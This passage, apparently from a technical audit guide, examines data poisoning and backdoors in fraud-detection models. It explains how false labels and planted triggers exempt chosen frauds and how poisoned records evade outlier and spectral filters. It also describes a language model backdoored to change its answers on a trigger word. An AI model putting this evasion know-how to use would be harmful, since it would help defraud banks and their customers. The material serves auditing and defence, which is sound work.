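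Against attackers with limited knowledge, this defence almost eliminated the losses for XGBoost, which fell to between 0 and 3,270 euros. The random forest still lost up to 30,054 euros, and the neural network up to 164,229. In one setting, the defence increased losses for the forest with the added detector by 32%, from 46,622 to 61,491 euros. Against an attacker with full knowledge, including of the defence, it reduced his takings by 18 to 84%, but the bank still did not detect him.

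The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. It was less effective at catching later ones, and in some SVM runs the weekly takings from fraud grew faster than they did without the defence, though from a much lower starting point.

The defence also increases false alarms by 13.37 to 82.72%, depending on the classifier. Without it, the XGBoost model already flagged 5% of legitimate payments, which would mean about 5 million false alarms a year at the bank in the running example. Even the smallest increase would add roughly 670,000 a year.

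The researchers compared their defence with two filters that remove unusual records before training. Neither filter helped consistently, because the attacker had made the frauds resemble the victim's normal payments. The researchers' own defence has a weakness for auditors, because it assumes that the training data were clean when the bank adopted the defence. It also adds made-up payments to the training set, which an auditor could mistake for tampering unless the bank documents them.

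*DEF-bench* (Di Pasquale, 2024–25), a newer thesis from the same university, tested defences against another kind of poisoning attack on banks and found a similar dependence on secrecy. The best defence, Rad-X, reduced losses by 96% against an attacker with no knowledge of the system and by almost 100% against one with partial knowledge, but by only 13% against one with full knowledge.

### How far the simulations apply to real banks

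The classifiers in the Milan experiments learned mostly from frauds that researchers had invented. Banking experts had validated the procedure for generating them, but real criminals may behave differently, and a classifier trained on real frauds might catch more or fewer of the disguised ones. The defence also prepares the model for roughly the attack that follows, because the simulated attacker and the simulated frauds in training both imitate a customer's usual amounts and times while using unfamiliar recipients. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that the bank's and the attacker's data came from the same institution, which probably made the attacker's imitation more accurate.

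The simulations also assume that no customer ever complains, which matters at least as much. The largest average loss in the limited-knowledge runs is about 13,000 euros per victim, and many people would notice that within two months. In the live card system of Nguyen and colleagues, most blocks came within ten days. Complaints would end many of the simulated attacks early and give the model correctly labelled examples of the attacker's method.

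Some of the experimental choices favoured the bank instead. The researchers tuned their classifiers to flag transactions so readily that around four in five alarms, or more, were false. A bank that tolerates fewer false alarms would let more of the disguised frauds through, so the amounts stolen in the experiments are a poor forecast of real losses. The experiments are better evidence that an outsider can get mislabelled frauds into the training data without access to the database, and that the number of such frauds depends heavily on the choice of classifier.

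### An early experiment with an online shop

Outsiders can sometimes change an existing label too. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes a 2021 experiment based on an online shop that treats unpaid orders as fraud. A customer of such a shop can change a label from "fraud" to "legitimate" by paying late, or possibly by dealing with customer support.

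The experimenters generated a small artificial dataset and trained two simple models on it, a linear regression and an SVM. They then calculated which false records would do the most harm, which requires good knowledge of the model and its data. With 100 such records, they reduced the accuracy of the linear regression from 91.5% to 56% and that of the SVM from 95% to 81.5%. They needed only 21 and 12 records, respectively, to make the models pass chosen frauds. The counts mean little for a bank with millions of payments, but they illustrate that an attacker can change far fewer records to get chosen frauds through than to damage a model generally.

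The narrow attack damaged the SVM more easily, and the experimenters attributed this to the SVM's greater ability to fit exceptions. Gradient-boosted trees also fit exceptions well, so they may share this weakness even though they did comparatively well in Milan, where the attacker could not choose his labels.

### Random and concentrated label flips

Label flipping means changing recorded labels while leaving the other fields unchanged. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes random flips from flips of strategically chosen records. Researchers often test with random flips, but an insider who wanted to protect particular frauds would have no reason to use them.

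Random flips are also easy to detect where fraud is rare. If someone randomly flipped 5% of all labels in the running example, about 5,000 frauds would become "legitimate" and almost 5 million legitimate payments would become "fraud". The recorded fraud rate would rise from 0.1% to 5.1%, which a simple count would reveal.

Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, report a dramatic effect from random flips in a set of one million insurance claims. After they flipped 5% of the labels, a random forest's recall fell from 88% to 47% and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. Zeng and colleagues repeat the recall figures in their survey, but the published results don't fit together. If *p* is the share of frauds in the test data, then

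accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-positive rate)

The reported false-positive rates are 0.5% before the attack and 2.8% after it. Solving for *p* gives a fraud share of 20% before and 45% after, although both should describe the same test. The paper is also inconsistent about whether labels were flipped only on frauds or on both kinds of claim. These figures are therefore unreliable for estimating the damage from a given number of false labels.

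In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping up to 20% of the training labels reduced a random forest's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits by at most 0.75 percentage points. Logistic regression lost about 7 points. Trees can tolerate scattered errors because each leaf averages over many records. If 90% of the payments in a leaf are fraudulent and someone flips 5% of the labels at random, 86% are still labelled as fraud.

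Concentrated label flips do not average out in this way. If a claims handler or investigator marks every fraud at one merchant as genuine, the training data has no correctly labelled frauds from that merchant to offset the false labels.

The closest measurement comes from a different field. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a model that recognises vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training labels, made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data. If β is the targeted group's share of the data and the damage stays within that group, then

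loss of accuracy ≤ β

In the running example, the 200 frauds that fit the exempted pattern are 0.0002% of all payments. Suppose an insider has relabelled them and the model now passes them all. It used to catch 80% of them, or 160, so it now makes 160 more errors in 100 million decisions. True recall falls from 80% to 79.84%. With 100,000 frauds a year, recall has a standard error of about 0.13 points from chance alone, so even a bank that knew every true label could easily overlook the change.

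However, the bank does not know every true label. If the test data contain the same false labels, the 200 frauds are not counted as frauds, and measured recall is 79,840 out of 99,800, or exactly 80%. Splitting the results by merchant would not help, because the bank's records would show no frauds at that merchant. The auditor needs evidence from outside the label column, such as refunds, complaints or the case files. The section on checking the training data explains how to use this evidence.

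### When false labels fail or spread

False labels do not guarantee an exemption. If the same kind of fraud occurs at other merchants with correct labels, the model may continue to flag it at the protected one. The effect also depends on which features the model has:

- **One merchant:** Many fraud systems use the merchant's past fraud rate as a feature. False labels lower that rate directly, so payments there may get lower scores even before the next retraining.
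- **One branch:** If no feature identifies the branch, the model cannot treat its customers separately. It may learn to pass similar payments everywhere, or learn almost nothing.
- **One customer group:** The model may pick up a feature that many members share, such as a new account or a certain postcode, and then exempt other people who share it.

An auditor who finds false labels at one branch should therefore also test similar payments elsewhere.

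Researchers have published few measurements of this kind of poisoning on real fraud classifiers. In *Understanding the Impact of Data Poisoning on Financial Fraud Detection*, Hong and Bhandari (2025) call the subject "underexplored" and announce experiments to find out how much poisoned data it takes to sharply reduce a card-fraud model's performance, but their abstract gives no results. Evidence on concentrated label flips in payment data still comes mainly from arithmetic and from experiments in other fields.

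False labels could take effect immediately in some newer models. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many kinds of tables and reads a set of labelled records each time it makes a prediction, so it can adapt to a bank's data without a separate training run. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests label flipping, which marks malicious records in that set as benign, and attacks that use a trigger. An auditor would need a copy of the labelled records that the model read for each decision, because repeating a training run would not help.

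## Hidden exemptions planted in a model

An insider who relabels one merchant's frauds uses a pattern that already exists in the data. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger in advance and later adds it to any fraudulent transaction he wants the model to pass. The model has to work normally on other transactions, because a visible drop in performance would prompt the bank to investigate.

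### Two conditions

Let *f* be the model that the bank would have trained without tampering, *g* the tampered model, and *T*(*x*) the record *x* with the trigger added. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, write the attacker's aim as two conditions. For a fraud classifier, they are:

- normal behaviour: *g*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for records *x* without the trigger
- exemption: *g*(*T*(*x*)) = "legitimate" for every record *x*, including frauds

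General poisoning, such as random label flipping, need not meet either condition. It usually makes the model worse on ordinary records without giving anyone a reliable way to get a particular fraud past it.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* measured the difference on network traffic, which the models had to classify as benign or malicious. When 20% of the labels were false, the highest level tested, accuracy fell to 88% in one model and stayed at 99% in another. With a trigger, ten poisoned records out of 2,000 made both models pass at least 96% of the malicious traffic that carried it. Even when 20% of the records were poisoned with the trigger, accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99.8%. The main trigger was an extreme value that a simple range check would find, so a subtler one might not work as well. XGBoost passed none of the triggered traffic, but it was trained on clean records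 as a control, so this doesn't show that it resists backdoors.

The normal-behaviour condition is hard for an auditor to check, because it compares *g* with *f* and the auditor usually has only *g*. A direct check would require a comparison model trained on trustworthy data. The exemption condition is stricter than a fraudster needs. In the running example, an exemption that let through only 150 of the 200 frauds would still be useful to him.

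### How boosted trees single out a rare combination

Suppose the exempted pattern in the running example is a payment of 40 to 45 euros to a garden centre before six in the morning. Many ordinary payments meet one of these conditions, but few meet all of them. A decision tree can isolate those few in one leaf with four successive tests, on the merchant category, the lower and upper limits of the amount, and the hour.

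The training program creates such a leaf if doing so reduces the model's errors enough. If the payments in the leaf all have the label "legitimate" but the model so far gives them a high fraud probability, their errors are large and point the same way. In the most common form of boosting for yes-or-no labels, the number in the leaf is

leaf value = sum of errors ÷ sum of *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is each record's current fraud probability. If all records in the leaf are labelled legitimate and have the same *p*, this simplifies to −1 / (1 − *p*), however many records there are. At a probability of 88% the leaf value is about −8.3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the tree takes 0.83 off the total. Five trees with the same leaf bring the probability just below 50%, and 19 bring it down to 12%. A model with 300 trees has plenty left for ordinary fraud. The calculation ignores the penalties that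 many programs apply to small leaves, which would slow the process.

Correctly labelled frauds in the same leaf counteract the exemption. If the program weights frauds to offset their rarity, each one counts 999 times in the running example, so the 200 frauds that fit the pattern count for 199,800 and the ordinary payments for 1,800. The leaf would then raise the score instead of lowering it. To plant the exemption through the data, someone has to relabel or remove those frauds, or add the pattern before any fraud uses it. In the last case, if customers later report frauds that fit the pattern, the next retraining would tend to remove the exemption.

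Training programs also have a minimum leaf size. If too few records fit the pattern, they must share a leaf with other payments, which dilutes the correction. This makes an exemption harder to plant but still possible, because the score is a sum over many trees whose leaves overlap in different ways, and that sum can single out a smaller group than any one leaf can.

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, describe three more obstacles for an attacker who doesn't know how the company prepares its data:

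- Many companies remove duplicates before training, which reduces a hundred identical records to one. Copies that differ in other fields survive.
- Data scientists drop features that add little to the model. A pattern that depends on a dropped feature is lost.
- A claimant cannot change some fields without making a false statement that the insurer could check, such as his age or the make of his car.

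### An insurer's experiment

Kühlem's team, from the German insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, tested how much these obstacles matter. They trained gradient-boosted trees (using LightGBM) and a neural network on each of two public datasets. One set of models predicted the amounts that health insurance customers would claim, and the other flagged fraudulent vehicle claims.

| | Health claims | Vehicle fraud |
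|---|---|---|
| Records | 13,904 after removing duplicates | 15,420, of which 6% fraudulent |
| Features available to LightGBM | 12 | 30 |
| Minimum leaf size | 27 | 170 |
| Learning rate of LightGBM | 0.225 | 0.039 |
| Added records needed | One halved the prediction for that record | Usually 200 or more to pass the copied claim |

The researchers designed three attack records for each dataset and added growing numbers of copies to the training data. The copies were identical in one series, while in the other the researchers varied most of the fields outside the chosen pattern. They then tested each model on 20 further records that had the pattern but otherwise differed.

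In the attacks on the health models, adding a single record roughly halved the predicted amount for that record, and adding a few lowered the predictions for other customers with the pattern. Both kinds of model were vulnerable to both identical and varied copies, and their average error on ordinary records did not noticeably change.

The attacks mostly failed on vehicle fraud, although the researchers added up to 1,000 records to a training set of 12,335. When they added identical copies of a claim, it usually took at least 200 before a model passed that claim. One pattern included a make of car that occurred only three times in the training data. The neural network passed the copied claim with that pattern after 40 additions, but it passed other claims with the pattern only after more than 200. When the copies varied, none of the three patterns worked on LightGBM, and the only one that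 affected the neural network was unreliable even after 1,000 additions.

Precision and recall stayed stable throughout, so an auditor who checked only those figures would have missed the 1,000 false records in the training data.

Kühlem and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. The health dataset has fewer features, and some of the influential ones have rare values that a model can easily associate with a chosen answer. The fraud data has more features and fewer usable rare values. The fraud models were also simpler, and the team had tuned them to catch as many frauds as possible, with a recall of 95.7% and a precision of about 12%. LightGBM flagged 727 of the 1,542 test claims and caught 88 of the 92 frauds. It also gave each fraud about 60 times the weight of a legitimate claim, so an added "legitimate" record had relatively little influence.

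The researchers then made the fraud models more complex. Allowing LightGBM up to 150 leaves per tree instead of 52 made no notable difference, because each tree used only about 36% of the training records, enough for about 30 leaves at the minimum of 170 records each. A further version with a minimum leaf size of 20, more trees and up to 500 leaves was drastically less robust. The team changed several settings at once, so we can't tell how much the leaf size alone contributed. An auditor still has reason to ask why someone loosened such settings, since a data scientist could do so to help planted records take effect.

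The contrast between the two datasets probably exaggerates how well fraud models resist being misled. In the health experiment, any large fall in the predicted amount counted as a success, but a fraud score had to drop below 0.5 to count. A model that flags almost half of all claims also starts from high scores, which are harder to push below the threshold. A bank's classifier that flags far fewer payments could be easier to mislead.

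### Near-perfect success in other experiments

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues had reported much higher success rates with an attack called Tabdoor. They tested it on data about forests, particle physics, loans and astronomical objects, but not fraud. Poisoning at most 3% of the training records produced success rates close to 100% in most settings, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The attack also worked on XGBoost.

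Some of their triggers combined individually common values that never occurred together in a clean record, so checking one field at a time would reveal nothing unusual. An auditor also could not safely limit the search to the most important features, because the researchers found no consistent link between a feature's importance and its effectiveness as a trigger.

In another version, the poisoned records kept their correct labels, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in most experiments. On the two datasets with two possible labels, it needed about twice as many poisoned records as the version with false labels. In a fraud system, the equivalent would be a series of honest payments that share an unusual combination of values.

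CatBack, the newer attack by Tajalli and colleagues, can use categorical fields, such as occupation, as well as numeric ones. It shifts each record slightly from its original values, so the poisoned records don't have to share one fixed combination of values that an auditor could search for. The researchers tested it on XGBoost and three neural networks, with 1% to 10% of the training records poisoned. They also uploaded poisoned data to Vertex AI, a Google service that prepares data and trains models automatically. The table gives success rates with 2% of the training records poisoned.

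| Dataset | Tabdoor on XGBoost | CatBack on XGBoost | CatBack on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 18.6% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Bank marketing | 99.3% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Forest cover | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Card fraud | 99.97% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Particle physics | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. On Vertex AI it fell by at most 0.34 percentage points, and the service gave no warning about the data or the model. The researchers designed the XGBoost attack using a different model, so the attacker did not need to know which model the victim would use. CatBack was less reliable on some neural networks. On the census data, for example, it succeeded 83% of the time against one network with 1% of records poisoned, and 79% of the time against another with 5% poisoned. Later sections cover how CatBack fared against data filters and model inspection.

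Only the card dataset, with about 285,000 payments, covers fraud, and its results provide little evidence about exemptions. All the CatBack figures in the table are for one target answer. In the card data that answer is "fraud", so the figures measure how often the trigger makes a model flag a payment, whereas an exemption has to make it pass one. The attack would also be easy to notice, because relabelling 2% of payments as fraud would raise the recorded fraud rate from 0.2% to about 2.2%.

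Tajalli and colleagues also ran the attack with "legitimate" as the target and reported success rates of about 99.9% on XGBoost. But their formula counts every record with the trigger, not only frauds, and 99.8% of the payments were legitimate. A model that ignored the trigger and caught every fraud could therefore score 99.8%. They also chose the poisoned records at random, so when they poisoned 1% of the full dataset, only about six of the roughly 2,850 poisoned records would have been frauds. A useful test would report the share of triggered frauds that the model labels legitimate and compare it with the share for an untampered model. The comparison matters because a clean model may also give the target answer, as one did in most cases with one trigger in Pleiter and colleagues' physics data.

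A fraudster also probably couldn't produce the CatBack trigger in a real payment, because most fields in this card dataset are anonymised mixtures of the original ones, which nobody can set directly. The attacks mostly failed on the vehicle claims used by Kühlem and colleagues, which were more realistic in this respect. The poisoned share was also large. In the running example, 1% of the year's payments would be a million records, 500 times as many as the exemption covers.

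### Data, code or model file

The backdoors in these experiments came from poisoned training records. Tajalli and colleagues note that an attacker can also alter the training code or edit the finished model. Retraining on the same data will probably reproduce a backdoor that came from poisoned records, but not one that someone edited into the finished model. Altered code can change records during loading, leaving the stored data clean. Retraining then reproduces the backdoor only if the auditor runs the altered code.

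The obstacles above, such as the minimum leaf size, apply only to training, so they do not restrict someone who edits the model file. But retraining removes the exemption, so at a bank that retrains daily, the attacker would have to edit the file every day or alter the release process. Some cryptographic backdoors, covered in a later section, can stay hidden even from an auditor who reads the whole file.

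Kühlem and colleagues consider the risk from outsiders relatively low in the situations they studied, but note that insiders with access to the models and data could carry out any of these attacks fairly easily.

### Fraud decisions by language models

A company could also ask a language model whether a payment looks suspicious. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, answers set questions about a text by choosing among permitted answers and giving probabilities. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the question is whether a series of large transfers from a new account should go to fraud review. The answer is yes, with a probability of 87%, but it changes to no, with a probability of 94%, when someone adds a trigger word to the text.

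This fraud example is only an illustration. The researchers trained NanoJev, a separate open model, to send customers' support tickets to the billing team whenever the text contained a trigger. The backdoor worked 76 to 98% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 93 to 100% of the time at 10%. The researchers did not test any fraud task or plant a backdoor in Jev itself, which would have required access to its training.

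The tampered models were also more accurate on clean inputs than the original NanoJev, at 90 to 94% compared with 84%, because their training data included many correct examples of the tasks. A company choosing on accuracy would have picked a tampered model. The paper does not report results for a model trained on the same examples without the poison, so it is unclear whether the backdoor reduced accuracy.

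Wang and colleagues did mislead the official Jev by adding false or manipulative text to its inputs, which is evasion. These tests did not involve fraud decisions either.

In the backdoor tests, a person's name worked better as a trigger than a rare word in every comparison, so an auditor who searched the training texts only for strange words could miss a name used as a trigger. The trigger had little effect on the two tasks that the attacker had not targeted, where the models still answered 92 to 95% of triggered inputs correctly. An auditor who happened to include the right trigger in a test would therefore probably see nothing unusual unless the test also covered the targeted task.

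## Checking the training data

An auditor who has the training data can check it against records that the model's developers do not control, such as the payment ledger and customers' disputes. This requires no machine learning and can reveal false labels and missing records that leave the model's performance figures unchanged. Automated filters search more widely for poisoned records, but an attacker can design records to pass them.

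### Reconciling the records

The payment ledger is the bank's accounting record of money that has moved. Every payment in it should appear once in the training data, unless a documented rule excludes it. The auditor matches the two by payment number and gets three lists:

- payments in the ledger that are missing from the training data
- training records with no payment in the ledger
- payments whose amount, date or merchant differs between the two

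If an engineer's filter drops one merchant's chargebacks, the list of missing payments will include them. The auditor should count that list by merchant and month, because 200 missing frauds would be hard to notice in a total that also includes test payments and other routine exclusions. Training records without a ledger entry may have been planted, but they may also be blocked payments, which never reach the ledger, so the auditor has to look for those in the authorisation log. Some banks may also train on simulated frauds, as in the defence of Paladini and colleagues, and should have a list of them.

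The auditor can also recalculate the aggregated features for a few thousand payments from the ledger. This would expose feature code that sets the count of recent payments to zero for certain accounts, if the sample includes one of them.

An auditor can test the labels by comparing the training data with the bank's dispute records. A payment that the bank refunded as fraud should have the label "fraud". Suppose an insider relabelled the 200 frauds in the running example as legitimate, and cardholders had disputed 150 of them. The comparison would return those 150, mixed with payments that customers disputed but later recognised as their own, and payments disputed after the bank extracted the data. Sorting the results by merchant, amount and investigator may reveal a cluster.

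An insider with access to both systems could alter the dispute record too. Card networks and merchants' banks keep their own records of chargebacks, so the auditor should get a copy from one of them. Matching the records won't reveal the other 50 frauds, because nobody disputed them.

These checks are useful only if the auditor has the data the model was actually trained on. A later section explains how data fingerprints can confirm this.

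### Label histories and label rates

For each label, the auditor needs to know where it came from (a chargeback, an investigator or the default after the dispute period), who entered it, when, and what it was before. If the bank stores only the current labels, the auditor can compare them with an old backup to see which ones differ.

Label changes from "fraud" to "legitimate" deserve the most attention, especially if someone made them long after the case closed or just before a training run. An honest correction normally has a reason recorded in the case file, such as a call from the customer.

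Duplicates are worth checking because they give a few false records more weight, as the copied claims did in Kühlem and colleagues' experiments. To find copies with small changes, the auditor can group records that match in nearly every field other than the payment number and date. Subscriptions produce many legitimate near-duplicates, so a group is more suspicious if its records share an unusual combination of values and appeared within a short time.

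An auditor can catch an individual investigator who falsifies labels by comparing how often each investigator records fraud. Suppose the bank has 50 investigators who each handle 3,600 randomly assigned cases a year and find fraud in about 1,600 of them, or 44%. An investigator who closes 200 of his fraud cases as genuine will record only 1,400, or 39%. That difference would stand out clearly, because the standard error from chance alone is about 0.8 percentage points. If ten investigators each falsified 20 cases, their rates would fall by only about half a point, which chance could easily explain.

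Comparing fraud rates by merchant is a weaker check. At the bank's average fraud rate of 0.1%, a merchant with 2,000 payments a year would be expected to have two frauds, and the chance of having none is about 14%. If an insider relabelled a merchant's frauds as legitimate, that merchant would look like thousands of others. The merchant's rate of refunds or complaints is more informative, because relabelling does not change it.

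When comparing months, the auditor should allow the same time for each month's labels to arrive, such as 90 days. Otherwise, recent months will appear to have less fraud because some disputes have not been filed yet.

### Relabelling a random sample

Some false labels match all of the bank's other records, for example when an investigator also falsified the case file. To find them, the auditor can have independent investigators re-adjudicate (judge again) a random sample of cases without seeing the original labels. The auditor should draw the sample, because the bank's team could choose easy cases.

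If a share *q* of the labels is false, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes at least one false label is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If a fraction *q* = 1% of the labels are false, a random sample of *n* = 299 records has just over a 95% chance of including at least one false label. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is approximately *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *q*, or about 300 records when 1% of labels are false and 3,000 when 0.1% are. If the new investigators would recognise only 60% of false labels, the auditor needs about 500 records instead of 300 at the 1% rate.

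The sample size depends heavily on where the auditor looks. In the table, one investigator has falsified the 200 labels in the running example.

| Records sampled | Total | False labels | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 100 million | 200 | about 1.5 million |
| Cases that investigators closed as genuine | about 100,000 | 200 | about 1,500 |
| That investigator's closed cases | 2,200 | 200 | 32 |

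A random sample of 300 from all payments would consist almost entirely of default labels and most likely include no case that an investigator had closed. The auditor should therefore divide the labels by source and draw a separate sample from each.

Stratifying also ensures that the auditor checks enough cases from small sources. Suppose a branch has closed only 300 cases, and 10% of those labels are false. A sample of 1,500 from all 100,000 closed cases would include four or five from that branch, and probably none of its false labels. A separate sample of 29 from the branch would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

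Default labels are harder to re-adjudicate because there is usually no case file, so the investigator has to ask the cardholder. A fraudster who opened the account under a false identity will confirm his own payments, so the investigator also has to check who the customer is. Re-adjudication also does not detect poisoned records whose labels are correct, such as those in one version of the Tabdoor attack.

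A false label may be an honest mistake, and a later section discusses how to establish who caused it and whether it was deliberate.

### Outlier filters

Automated filters examine every record, which no team of investigators could do. The simplest ones look for outliers, meaning records unlike the rest. Two common methods define "unlike" differently:

- Isolation Forest divides the data again and again by random questions, such as whether the amount is above 312 euros. A record that is soon alone in its group counts as an outlier.
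- DBSCAN looks for regions where many records lie close together, and treats records outside all such regions as outliers.

Tajalli and colleagues ran Isolation Forest and DBSCAN on data they had poisoned with their CatBack attack. In the census dataset, 520 of the 26,048 rows (2%) were poisoned. Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. DBSCAN flagged 94 of the poisoned rows and 14,204 clean ones. Only 0.7% of the rows it flagged were poisoned, so an auditor would have done better by picking rows at random. On the larger forest dataset, Isolation Forest again found none of the 9,296 poisoned rows, while DBSCAN flagged 2,123 of them and 63,079 clean ones.

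The filters failed because the poisoned records were not unusual. CatBack starts from real records and keeps every value within the range found in the data. Fraud data also helps the attacker because a good fraud already resembles a customer's normal payments. A payment of 42 euros to a garden centre at five in the morning has an ordinary amount and merchant, and some honest customers shop at that hour. But a customer who buys a car or goes on a long trip may look very unusual. In the running example, a filter that flagged the most unusual 1% of payments would return a million payments a year.

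Outlier filters also usually ignore the label, so they give the same result if someone changes only the label. A filter can instead compare each record's label with the labels of the most similar records. This may expose a single relabelled fraud among correctly labelled ones, but not a group of similar frauds that someone has relabelled together.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

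Other filters use a trained model's internal representations of the records. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers for each input, and the network bases its answer on the last list. If a trigger strongly influences the answer, records with the trigger may produce similar lists even when their original fields differ.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this effect to find poisoned images. Their method has five steps:

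1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For all records with the same label, take the list of numbers from a late layer and subtract the group's average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which these lists vary most.
4. Give each record the score (list · *v*)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned records, and train again.

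In tests on small photographs, 250 poisoned images (5% of one label) were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The filter removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. After retraining, the backdoor had almost no effect. The same calculation did not work when applied directly to the images, because the signal was too weak.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must succeed. Let ε be the poisoned share of a label's records, and let σ be an upper limit on how widely both the clean and the poisoned records spread in any direction. Then the filter can reliably separate the two groups if

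distance between the groups' averages ≥ σ √(6 / ε)

With ε = 5%, the required distance is about 11σ. In the running example, the 200 relabelled frauds are among 99.9 million records labelled "legitimate", so the required distance is about 1,700σ. If the auditor applies the method only to the 2,200 cases that one investigator closed as genuine, the required distance falls to about 8σ, so stratifying by source helps here too. The method may also work at shorter distances, but this isn't guaranteed.

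CatBack mostly evaded this filter. Tajalli and colleagues gave the detector the true share of poisoned records, which a real auditor would not know, and chose settings they considered least favourable to the attacker. They report that the attack still evaded detection in over 78% of cases in their introduction, but more than 75% in their detailed results. The filter often removed as many records from untargeted labels as from the targeted one, which made the model worse on clean data.

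The method is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, has each member apply the method to its own records, so no member has to share them. A dishonest member could skip this step.

Activation clustering also works on the last lists of numbers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, group the records by the label the network gives them, compress the lists and divide each group into two clusters. In their experiments on images and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned records ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones. The method always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the auditor needs a way to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three:

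- Compare the sizes. Clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned records formed a small cluster.
- Measure how clearly the clusters separate, using a silhouette score. The researchers suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller cluster is suspect.
- Train a new model without one cluster and let it classify the records in that cluster. If it gives most of them a different label from the recorded one, they are probably poisoned.

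The first two tests may be unreliable for payments. Legitimate payments include groceries, rent and plane tickets, so they may form small, clearly separate clusters without any tampering. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that even with images, the silhouette scores of clean and triggered sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. It used backdoors that models had acquired in normal training, not planted ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may not produce separate clusters.

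The retraining test is more useful to an auditor because it also works with gradient-boosted trees and with any suspect group. The auditor could train a model without one investigator's closed cases and see how many of those cases it flags as fraud. Many honestly closed cases were false alarms and will also score highly, so the auditor should repeat the test for other investigators and compare the results.

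The other tests rely on a neural network's layers, which boosted trees lack. An auditor could instead use the list of leaves that a record reaches, but the results above do not show how well that would work.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, point out that stronger attacks have broken filters of this kind. They also describe a trade-off for the attacker, in which adding more poisoned records makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Their evidence comes from image models, and they found that attackers who can edit the model itself largely avoid this trade-off.

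### Influence estimation

If an auditor already knows of a fraud that the model wrongly passes, influence estimation can help find the training records responsible. The influence of a training record *z* on a payment *x* is

*I*(*z*, *x*) = error on *x* without *z* − error on *x* with *z*

where "without" means that the model trained on all records except *z*. If *x* is a known fraud, the records with the most negative influence are those that pushed its score towards "legitimate". The auditor can then check where their labels came from.

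Calculating this exactly would require retraining the model once for every record, or 100 million times in the running example. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) introduced a faster estimate called BoostIn. For each tree, BoostIn checks whether *z* and *x* fall into the same leaf. If they do, it estimates how much *z* changed the number in that leaf and how much this changed the error on *x*. It then adds up these effects over all trees, assuming that removing *z* would not have changed the questions in them. In most of the tests, which covered 22 datasets and four common software packages, BoostIn performed as well as or better than existing methods. It was also about 10,000 times faster than the previous leading method for trees.

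The exact calculation was surprisingly poor at finding groups of records. It identified the single most influential record, but removing the two records it ranked highest had less effect on average than removing only the first. Taking out one record can change the questions in the trees, which disturbs the ranking of the others. Poisoning usually involves many records, so an auditor should not assume that the slow, exact method is better.

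Brophy and colleagues also used influence to look for false labels without starting from a suspicious payment. They flipped 40% of the training labels at random, ranked the training records by how much they harmed the model's predictions on a set of validation records, and counted the flipped labels in the worst 5 to 30%. BoostIn was among the best methods, but it barely beat a much simpler one, which sorts records by how far the model's predictions are from their labels.

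Both approaches are likely to do worse when the false labels are concentrated. A common measure of disagreement for a record labeled "legitimate" is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's fraud probability. If the model gives a payment a probability of 88%, the value is 2.1, which would put the record high on the auditor's list. Once the model has learned the exemption and gives the same payment a probability of 12%, the value is only 0.13. Similarly, if validation records have the same false labels, the poisoned records appear to improve the model.

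Methods that judge training records by their effect on performance can find a backdoor only if the auditor has validation records that contain the trigger. As Chen and colleagues note, the people checking a model normally don't have any.

### Certificates for decision trees

Another approach is to limit the damage a given number of bad records could do, without having to find them. A certificate is a proof that one particular prediction would have stayed the same even if up to *n* training records had been malicious.

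*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives an example with 13 records, each with a number and a colour. The best single question for predicting the colour is whether the number is at most 10. Nine records meet this condition, and seven of those are white, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white. Suppose an attacker added up to two of the 13 records. Removing two white records from the nine leaves five white records out of seven, or 71%, while removing the two black ones leaves 100% white. The best question stays the same whichever two records are removed, so the tree still classifies 5 as white in every case.

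To check by brute force whether malicious training records could have changed a decision tree's answer, an auditor would retrain the tree without each possible set of suspect records. With 13 records and up to two suspects, that would take 92 trees, and with 1,000 records and up to ten suspects, about 10²³. A tool called Antidote instead calculates the best and worst possible values at each question on the path that a record takes through the tree. In one test on handwritten digits, it took 90 seconds to prove that an image would keep its label even if 192 training records were malicious.

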